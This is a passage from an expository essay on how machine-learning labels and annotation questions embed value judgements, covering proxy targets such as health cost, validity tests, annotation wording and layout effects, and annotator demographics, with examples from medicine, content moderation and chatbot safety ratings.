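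Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. In earlier experiments at Twitter, however, people had spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement than when the newest came first. Time spent and survey answers can therefore lead to different conclusions about what users value. When Milli's team re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that they already agreed with. Survey answers are also a proxy, since people may ask for what they think they ought to want. A company that chooses between the two measures has to make a value judgement about whether a user's impulses or considered answers are the better guide to that user's interests. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply raises the same difficulty, because it records the user's approval rather than whether the reply was correct.

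### Outcomes that never happened

Even with a perfect record of every patient's illness, the hospital might still have the wrong label. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between how a dataset operationalises the target and how decision makers define it. The mismatch is often subtle. Decision makers typically want to know what would happen in a situation that may never arise, such as a patient going without treatment, whereas the data record what did happen.

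In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, an infection would become dangerous in 30 if nobody treated it. Doctors treat all 100, and only 5 deteriorate. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk. It scores well on new records from the same hospital because doctors there treat everyone too. But a doctor who sends the next patient home untreated because of this prediction exposes that patient to a 30% risk. Tal lists overestimated accuracy, wasted resources and harm to patients among the consequences of this bias, and stresses that it persists even without gaps in the data or health disparities between groups.

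Obermeyer and colleagues were aware of a related problem in the care programme. Let $H_i(0)$ be how ill patient *i* will be without the programme and $H_i(1)$ how ill they will be with it. The benefit is $H_i(0) - H_i(1)$, but nobody can observe both values for the same patient. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption fails for someone who is very ill with a disease that extra appointments cannot slow.

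Predicting risk may fail in schools as well. A Wisconsin system warns schools which pupils are at risk of dropping out, but an observational study cited by Liu and colleagues suggested that it had little or no effect on how pupils fared. One possible explanation is that schools can't tell from a list of likely dropouts which pupils they are able to help.

Target specification bias is mostly a factual error. Once the doctor has asked for the risk without treatment, 5% is the wrong answer by purely epistemic standards. A defender of neutral labels can reasonably reply that a better specification would correct the error without any value judgement.

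### Drawing the categories

After choosing an outcome, developers must decide how finely to divide it. The Mars team wanted a map for choosing where a rover could land, and its accuracy rose when it merged 14 terrain types into 5. Merging categories can never lower a given model's score. If coarse sand and fine sand are merged into "sand", the model's correct answers remain correct, and confusing the two no longer counts as an error. The rise is therefore no evidence that the five types are better. As Högberg and colleagues say, mission planners have to decide which distinctions matter for the landing. If one of the merged types traps wheels, the five-type map could be more dangerous despite its higher score.

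The compiler of the mushroom data also merged categories by recording "unknown" mushrooms as "poisonous". This does little harm to someone picking mushrooms to eat, but a toxicologist looking for features associated with poison will be learning partly from harmless species. The compiler could have kept the caution and made every label true by calling the merged category "not known to be safe". Högberg and colleagues note that nobody knows how many machine-learning papers would have reached different conclusions if the unknown mushrooms had stayed in a separate category.

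Merging categories can also be unfair to people. The UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. According to Coston, it used claims that contained an inaccuracy as its proxy, so a claimant who misread a form got the same label as one who lied. Amsterdam's welfare office labelled applications "investigation-worthy" instead. Whether a form contains a mistake is a factual question, but the merged category makes it easy to overlook the policy decision to treat everyone who makes one as a suspect.

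### Questions to ask of a label

Psychologists faced these problems long before computer scientists did, because they cannot observe intelligence or depression directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added convergent and discriminant validity in 1959, and Samuel Messick later argued that a test's validity also depends on the consequences of using it. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this framework to machine learning in 2021.

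| Type of validity | Question to ask of a label | Answer for cost as a label for health need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all the important parts of the construct? | No, it leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Broadly, but the relation differs by race |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid tracking things it is not meant to measure? | No, it also tracks access to care |
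| Consequential | What happens to people when someone acts on it? | Healthier patients get places ahead of sicker ones |

A check of convergent validity needs care because good agreement on average can conceal a pattern in the disagreements. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, in order to study pay. The model did very well on the usual check, which is to read some of the advertisements labelled "remote" and count how many really are. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and finding this error required reading a sample of the advertisements labelled "not remote". Within comparable groups, the missed jobs paid about 8% more than those it caught. Better-paid jobs tend to have longer advertisements, in which the word "remote" may appear only once. As a result, the labels understated the pay advantage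 of remote work by nearly 40%, and labelling more advertisements would not have helped. This was not a dispute about values, since "remote" is a factual label.

Whether consequences should count as part of validity is debatable, since a thermometer is no less accurate when somebody misuses the reading. Considering them is still useful, because a harmful result is sometimes the first sign that a label measures the wrong thing. But it requires a view on which results are harmful, which makes a value judgement part of the assessment.

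### Testing for an impermissible outcome

Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The user names one or more permissible proxies, $Y_1$ to $Y_M$, and an impermissible one, $\tilde{Y}$, which for ethical or practical reasons the model ought not to be predicting. A law school might name grades as permissible and race as impermissible. The model *f* has discriminant validity in this sense if its expected loss is higher for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one:

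$$E[L(\tilde{Y}, f(X))] > E[L(Y_j, f(X))] \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, M$$

In other words, it must predict race worse than it predicts each measure of success. Some ability to predict race is acceptable, since race and success may be correlated for historical reasons. With several permissible proxies, the test has four steps:

1. For each outcome, use a set of held-out cases to convert the model's score into a probability of that outcome.
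2. On a further set of cases, calculate the loss for every outcome and every person.
3. For each person, rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted, and take the average rank of the impermissible one.
4. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how often chance alone would rank the impermissible outcome so badly. If this is rare, the model passes.

A model may fail the test only because the sample is too small, so failing does not prove the model invalid. Coston designed the test to make a false pass unlikely, and as a result many failures are inconclusive.

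In the main example, a simple model uses law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was added as a fourth outcome, it was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of students, and the model passed, but when race was the fourth, it was the best predicted for 91%, and the model failed. A second model, trained so that its internal representation would conceal race, also failed.

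The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of students in these data are white. Step 1 would convert a score that contains no information about any student into a 93% probability of being white for everyone, and the average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) would be about 0.25. For above-median grades, the same score would become a probability of 50%, with a loss of 0.69. The score would seem to predict race better than grades, although it predicts neither. Coston includes step 1 to stop differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but the step cannot remove this distortion.

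Coston also reports a figure that does not depend on base rates. Given a random white student and a random non-white student, the model scores the white student higher 89% of the time. The model was trained to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median, but given one student above the median and one below, it ranks them correctly only 63% of the time. This comparison, more than the test, gives good reason to worry about the model.

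Coston also tried the test on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County in Florida. The test did not show that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25, and the result for race narrowly missed the threshold (a p-value of 0.0255 where 0.025 was needed). Coston warns that even a pass would mean little here, because the test assumes without checking that re-arrest, the permissible proxy, is valid. A model could predict re-arrest far better than it predicts race and still be a poor guide to offending. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and so had no opportunity to reoffend.

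The health-cost algorithm might well have passed a test that treats cost as permissible. Obermeyer's team trained a model on cost, and its highest-risk group was 14.1% Black, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample, so its scores were a weak guide to a patient's race. The harm came from what cost left out, which such a test cannot detect.

### When the measure becomes the concept

All these tests assume that a construct differs from its measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman seemed to deny this in 1927, when he wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On his view, two physicists who measure length by different procedures strictly have two concepts and ought to use two names. This view became known as operationalism, and psychologists took it up. One of them, Edwin Boring, had already written in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". A hospital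 that reasoned the same way could define health need as predicted cost. Black patients with lower costs would then need less care by definition, and there would be nothing to correct.

Hardly anyone in machine learning holds the theory that a concept is nothing more than the way it is measured, but Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, finds that some researchers write as if they did. In a 2015 study of Rwanda, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues asked about 900 mobile phone subscribers what assets they owned, combined the answers into a wealth index, and trained a model to predict the index from call records. Averaged by district, the predictions correlated at 0.92 with a national household survey. The article describes this as predicting poverty. The main attraction of such models is that they could give fresh estimates between surveys, but the index covers things like housing, televisions and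 cars, which change slowly and which a family may still own a month after losing its income.

Mussgnug thinks the index is popular because it is freely available and because phone records and satellite images predict it well. Calling the index "poverty" makes a model look useful to governments and spares its developers from justifying the target. He concludes that this habit serves a strategic purpose and is not just naivety. His reasons are that it is most common with convenient targets and that researchers could easily have written "wealth index". This evidence is thin, because someone who had given little thought to measurement would also be likely to choose the convenient index and use the loose word.

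Whatever the motive, defining poverty as what an index measures keeps the value judgements behind the index out of discussion. A critic who complains that the index ignores hunger is, by that definition, talking about something other than poverty. Development economists, by contrast, debate these judgements openly and often consult the people concerned, because being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa.

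Operational definitions have a legitimate use. The philosopher Uljana Feest has argued that early psychologists such as Stanley Stevens and Edward Tolman used them as temporary rules about which experiments counted as evidence, so that research on a poorly understood phenomenon could begin, and did not mean them to capture the whole meaning of a term. Mussgnug would allow the same in new areas of machine learning if researchers are explicit about it and treat the definition as preliminary. He quotes one team that announced that "poverty" in its paper meant a particular international index. Like "toxic as guideline G defines it", this wording lets readers see the condition and reject it.

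### Deciding which construct to predict

Validity tests assess how well a label measures a given construct. They could show the hospital that cost is a poor measure of need, but not that it ought to give places to the neediest patients. Suppose the programme would help a gravely ill woman a little and a moderately ill man a great deal. A hospital that puts need first will choose the woman, one that wants to do the most good will choose the man, and one that wants to save money will choose whichever of them is more likely to end up in the emergency department without help. Perfect measures of need, benefit and avoidable cost would not settle which of these aims the hospital should pursue. The manufacturer's combined index doesn't avoid the choice either, because somebody had to decide how much weight to give to health and how much to cost.

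Once a hospital has announced that places will go to the patients with the most chronic conditions, defenders of neutral labels are right that whether a label identifies those patients is a factual question. People of any political persuasion can check the answer.

The choice of outcome remains even without a model. Liu and colleagues describe research on how American housing agencies use written priority rules to decide who gets rent vouchers. The rules loosely combined traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help, a preference for locals and concern for people's health, with no stated outcome for the vouchers to achieve. An agency that wanted to train a model for the same purpose would first have to specify one.

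## Writing the question that annotators answer

Many constructs have no existing record that could serve even as a proxy. A forum that wants labels for hateful comments usually has to pay people to read the comments, and somebody has to write the question they answer. Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording alter the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. They add that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts, so wording affects whether a comment is labelled "hateful" more than it affects how a numeral on a scanned form is labelled.

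### Describing a comment or judging it

Suppose the forum's rules ban obscene language. It can ask annotators a descriptive question, "Does this comment contain obscene language?", or a normative one, "Does this comment break the rule against obscene language?" The descriptive question looks more objective, and software can then mark every comment that contains obscene language as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods produce the same labels. They invented four sets of rules, each banning three features.

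| Setting | Features that violate the code | Extra violations under the descriptive question |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
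| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, annotators marked which of the three features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. In the normative condition, other annotators read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

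The descriptive labels implied more violations in all four settings. A gap of 15 percentage points means three more annotators out of 20 found a violation. Annotators in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63.3% of contentious meals, which the team defined as those with at least 20% disagreement in their descriptive labels. The figure for comments was only 3.5%, which chance alone could produce because the test used a 5% threshold. The evidence that wording matters for comments therefore comes from the significant shift in the average over all 2,000 comments, not from differences on individual comments.

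The annotators who saw the code may have known more about the situation. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may show very little for a nightclub. The team therefore gave a third group the descriptive questions with some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. On average, this group's labels still differed from the normative ones, and the difference was significant for as many as half of the contentious items. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, it raised the share of items that differed from the normative condition to about 10%.

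Models trained on the labels showed the same gap. The researchers trained an image model or a language model on each set and tested it on new items with normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and flagged more violations where people had found none. On average, accuracy fell as much as it did when 20% to 40% noise was added to the labels or at least half of the training data was discarded. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The comment models' results varied a good deal between training runs, so these two figures are less certain than those for images.

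### Leniency or accuracy

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a false accusation, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone. This would be inductive risk within a single label. An annotator who is 60% sure that a word is obscene should answer "yes" if both mistakes are equally bad, but "no" if a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. The answer then depends on a value judgement about how bad each mistake is, which the dataset doesn't record. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how bad annotators thought each mistake was. The study did make two simpler explanations less likely. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

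People may also interpret a rule by considering its purpose. An obscene word in a congratulatory message breaks the wording of the forum's rule but hardly conflicts with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports an experiment in which both a rule's text and its purpose affected whether language models found a violation, much as they do for people. Changes to the instructions and the rating scale shifted the models' answers but did not remove this pattern.

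Part of the gap could arise because more questions give annotators more chances to make a mistake. If annotators carelessly answer "yes" to 5% of questions about harmless items, one question about the rule produces false violations 5% of the time, but about 14% of annotators will answer "yes" to at least one of three questions about features. The drop in reported features doesn't rule this out, because someone who has just answered "no violation" has little reason to mark a feature.

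Whatever the cause, a critic can object that the lenient answers are the biased ones. A school that bans fried food hasn't authorised annotators to overlook doubtful plates, and giving a commenter the benefit of the doubt disadvantages the person insulted. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice against protected groups cannot explain a gap that also appears with meals and dogs. But a general reluctance to condemn would also be a bias, and it would affect those judgements too. The lower accuracy of models trained on descriptive labels cannot settle the matter either, because the test treated the normative labels as correct. If tested on descriptive labels, the models trained on normative labels would presumably have made more errors, by missing violations.

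The objection is strongest for features with a clear boundary. An annotator who ignores the slogan on a T-shirt because its wearer might get into trouble makes a factual mistake. "Large" and "obscene" have no exact boundary, so annotators can reasonably consider the consequences when deciding where to draw the line. Asking the descriptive question about such words isn't neutral, because annotators still have to draw a line, but without knowing what will depend on it. The forum can reduce the problem by telling annotators how sure they must be before they report a violation.

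Work on language models has found related effects. According to *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), obligation words such as "should" strongly bias the models' judgements about what people are obliged to do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presents six models with two candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group, and compares their answers about who is most likely to get something with their answers to a normative version of the question. These answers ought to differ sometimes, because someone can correctly predict which applicant a landlord will choose and still think the choice unfair. Balagopalan's result is more surprising because the code made the verdict depend entirely on the features.

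### One standard or many opinions

The wording also determines whose standard annotators apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, want dataset creators to choose openly between two approaches. Under the *prescriptive* paradigm, annotators apply one standard from written guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. Under the *descriptive* paradigm, they give their own views. The name "descriptive" can mislead, because the labels describe what annotators believe, whereas a descriptive question asks what is in the comment.

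To show the contrast, the team had 60 people, in groups of 20, label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had split two to one on every tweet. The table gives the agreement within each group as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instruction | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 0.20 |
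| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a one-sentence definition) | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than a request for personal opinions, even though the question that came with it seemed objective. Annotators probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The detailed guidelines produced much more agreement, but this shows only that people can follow a standard, not that the standard is a good one. Annotators would probably agree even more if the guidelines counted every tweet with a question mark as hateful.

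In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to mark 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not. One group received detailed rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. Another received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The first group was right 85.6% of the time and the second 74.9%. However, a researcher had set the correct answers by applying the detailed rules, so annotators who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail were marked wrong even if wheelchair users could manage it easily. The experiment shows that people follow rules more closely when the rules are clear, which is useful if the rules are good.

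A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can fix either problem. Outsiders can read the standard and challenge it. But someone has to decide which belief to encode, and the guidelines will never cover every case. In 2021 a whistleblower revealed that Facebook's guidelines were 300 pages long.

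Developers can look for problems with their criteria before they commit to final labels. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) have several annotators answer each criterion as a separate yes-or-no question. They then look for criteria on which the annotators often disagree, and for pairs of criteria that often apply to the same sentence. In a trial on sales arguments in commercial documents, a few criteria caused most of the instability. Nearly half of the sentences that fit at least one category also fit another, although experts had designed the categories to be mutually exclusive.

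Data collected under the descriptive paradigm work like a survey. They can show which comments divide people, or how acceptable a model's decisions would be to its users. A representative survey needs dozens or hundreds of suitable annotators per comment, and groups may differ systematically in their answers. Since there is no official right answer, it is hard to distinguish an unusual opinion from a careless click. A majority vote discards the disagreement that the survey was meant to record.

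Labels are hard to interpret when the instructions mix fixed criteria with annotators' own opinions. Röttger and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset whose annotators were given 11 specific criteria, including whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. If two annotators disagree about that criterion, they may have different views of what is problematic, or one of them may have overlooked the hashtag. A company can't rely on the labels to enforce its policy, because they partly reflect personal opinions. They also can't be treated as a survey of opinion, because annotators were partly following instructions and at most three people labelled each tweet.

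Balagopalan and colleagues identified a problem that good guidelines do not remove. They point out that the prescriptive question in Röttger's experiment still has annotators judge whether a post fits a definition, not whether it breaks a rule. A forum could define "obscene" in great detail and still end up with a filter that flags more posts than its moderators would.

### Layout, order and priming

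Kern and colleagues gave all annotators the same definitions and varied only the screen layout. They randomly assigned each of 917 American annotators to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
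| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Across the designs, the highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter higher than the lowest. The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest positive labels in both categories. Annotators who labelled all the tweets for one category and then for the other gave fewer positive labels in the second round, perhaps from fatigue. The size of the order effect is uncertain. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, the rate of hate speech labels was 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. With two screens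 per tweet, Kern's team found a difference of only 1.4 points.

The team then trained language models on the labels from each layout. Accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Kern and colleagues interpret the layout as adding noise if each tweet has a true label, or as changing the concept that the model learns if the different labels are equally valid. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from the others, which fits noise better than five distinct concepts.

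Even the previous item can affect a label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found such effects in three datasets. Annotators may avoid or favour the label they have just given, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order would spread these effects across the items but not stop them.

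Priming changes what annotators think about when they answer. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary or friendly. Models trained on two widely used datasets were more likely to label these tweets offensive or abusive than other tweets. The researchers collected five new annotations for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. One group of annotators saw only the tweet, another also saw its probable dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the proportion of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

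| Condition | Could offend anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about race significantly lowered ratings of offence on both questions, while information about dialect did so only on the question about offence to anyone. The wording of the question mattered at least as much. Without priming, changing "you" to "anyone" raised the proportion of offensive ratings by nearly 16 points.

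The lower figures are not necessarily correct. Some annotators may have understood the tweets better, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that priming can also strengthen annotators' prejudices. But leaving out the dialect is no more neutral than including it, because annotators then judge the words by the conventions of whatever dialect they assume.

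Priming can also raise ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people prompted to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 people without the prompt. The prompted group's answers also varied more, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 2.05 bits against 1.88. Some of that extra variety may come from group size, since each item had about 20 raters with the prompt and 15 without it.

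Replacing people with language models does not remove the effects of wording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring an instruction's clauses without changing its intended meaning shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave the same altered instructions to people and to five models. New sets of answer options affected both. Misspelling or reordering the options affected the models more, although each change had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks. Asking annotators to be careful changed people's emotion labels but hardly affected the models. People who rate chatbot answers may also be sensitive to wording, but the evidence in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine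 Preferences* (2026) comes from only 15 people.

### Three versions of the forum's question

The comment that mocks a social group, which ten annotators judged earlier, shows what the forum gains by choosing its wording deliberately. Its original question was whether the comment was toxic. It could instead use one of these:

| Version | Instruction to annotators |
|---|---|
| Feature present | Does this comment make fun of people for belonging to a social group? Answer yes even if you think the joke is harmless. |
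| Rule broken | Rule 4 bans comments that ridicule people for belonging to a social group. Members of a group may joke about it among themselves. Does this comment break rule 4? If you are not confident, choose "refer to a moderator". |
| Offensive to you | Do you personally find this comment offensive? Please ignore what other people might think. |

If the forum wants to compare the versions, it should give them to different people, so that one answer does not influence the next.

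All ten annotators could answer "yes" to the first version, including the six who saw nothing wrong with the comment. The label would mean only that the comment makes fun of a group, so someone who approves of mockery could apply it as well as anyone else. The forum could use these labels to count mocking comments. If it used them to decide which comments to delete, it would also delete friendly jokes within a group. Balagopalan's results suggest that the forum would then be harsher than annotators who knew the rule.

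In the second version, "yes" means the annotator is confident that the comment breaks rule 4. Annotators need to see the surrounding discussion, since they may not be able to tell from the comment alone whether the joke comes from inside the group. If several annotators disagree, the forum should check whether the rule is clear. These are the right labels for a filter that enforces rule 4, and a member who thinks the rule is prudish knows to object to the rule itself.

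The third version would probably split the panel four to six, as before. Each answer describes only the person giving it, and it is correct if that person is sincere. Before the forum can delete anything based on these answers, it has to decide whose offence counts and how much offence is too much.

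## Choosing who labels

When annotators report whether a comment offends them, the result depends on whom the forum asks. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item. With so few people, a single annotator can decide the outcome. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a test in which three people rated emojis that language models had produced to go with sentences. Differences between the annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between the models, which the test was supposed to measure, accounted for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but would have come first without one annotator's ratings and last without another's.

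The models in that test were so similar that almost any disturbance would have changed their ranking. A larger panel would make such a ranking more stable, but it would not correct for an outlook that everyone on the panel shares and other people lack.

### Identity and attitudes

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. The table shows the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, between annotators' beliefs and their average ratings. A dash means there was no significant association.

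| Annotator's belief | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 | – | – |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Race mattered less than these beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than White annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations), but did not rate them as significantly more racist. Scores for racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in how racist annotators found these posts. Part of that link is nearly true by definition, because someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The questionnaire measured, among other things, whether people deny that racial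 inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. The result still matters for the forum, because it could recruit a racially balanced panel and end up with very different labels depending on its members' beliefs.

In a second study by the same team, designed to be closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist and more offensive. For anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

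The DICES dataset, which Aroyo's team built at Google, has far more ratings per item. It includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of race and age, and had each of them rate every conversation on 16 safety questions. It then excluded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to 990 other conversations, for 252 raters in total. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

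Across all the conversations, race by itself made no clear difference, but some combinations of race and gender did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex. The statistical model had no term for country, and many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so their result may have more to do with where they live than with ethnicity. Another reason for caution is that Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with everyone else as one sign of an unreliable rater. They inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing anybody, but this check could still exclude sincere dissenters from a dataset meant to preserve disagreement.

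### Predicting one person's label

If groups label differently, knowing an annotator's group ought to help predict that annotator's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on part of the dataset in which LGBTQ+ participants had higher odds of rating a comment as toxic. Their sample had 5,002 annotators and 22,360 comments. They compared three versions of a language model:

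1. The first had a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels.
2. The second also had a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all the women or everyone aged 25 to 34.
3. The third had the same shared layers, but the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

For female annotators, the three versions scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 on a measure of accuracy that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. Using the real groups did not significantly improve scores for any gender, age, education level or sexual orientation.

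The first version had already learned from an average of about 17 labels per person, which may have taught it whatever the group would have revealed. In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore included people the model had not seen before. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on ratings by 2,614 Americans of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and chatbot safety. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for familiar annotators, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the demographic details barely helped. The improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which in effect let the model identify them as individuals.

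These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a certain comment toxic. A majority vote among 1,001 people will almost certainly produce the label "toxic" if they come from the first group and "not toxic" if they come from the second. Yet someone who guesses one person's answer from their group will be right only 55% of the time. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. The forum has good reason to care about the make-up of its panel, but it can't treat one gay annotator's answers as representative of gay users.

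Group differences may also be confined to certain comments. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed two complete datasets of offensive and hateful language and found no demographic trait or attitude that had a clear effect by itself. Some traits mattered in combination with the wording. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can miss modest differences between groups. In a study of sexist tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 8% of the variation to demographics and found that the content of the tweet mattered far more. An average over thousands of tweets can hide a large gap on a few of them, as with the lynching conversation.

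### Experts

Experts, the obvious choice for some labels, disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. Högberg and colleagues therefore reject two idealised views of the expert. One treats the expert as an oracle who always gives the right answer, and the other as a sensor, an impersonal instrument that registers what is there.

Variation in labels refutes the oracle view but is less of a problem for the sensor view, because the user of a fluctuating thermometer can still repeat the measurement and estimate the error. A consistent bias would be more serious. Radiologists who dread missing a cancer may call doubtful shadows malignant. Their labels then contain a judgement about which mistake is worse, and asking more radiologists with the same fear will not remove it. A biopsy can reveal the bias, at least for patients who have a biopsy.

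A recorded verdict also leaves out much of what the expert knows. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical AI by Lebovitz and others, which found that the ground truth contained the "know-what" of clinical practice but not the "know-how". The label "malignant" is know-what, while know-how might include comparing the scan with last year's, or realising that the image is too poor to judge and ordering another. A model trained on the verdicts learns to go from image to conclusion without any of this. Testing it on the same experts' labels also can't show whether it has surpassed them.

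No independent test can settle whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In the DICES data, one of Google's trust and safety experts labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five others checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the majority verdict of the 104 raters in 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these (30% of all conversations), the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

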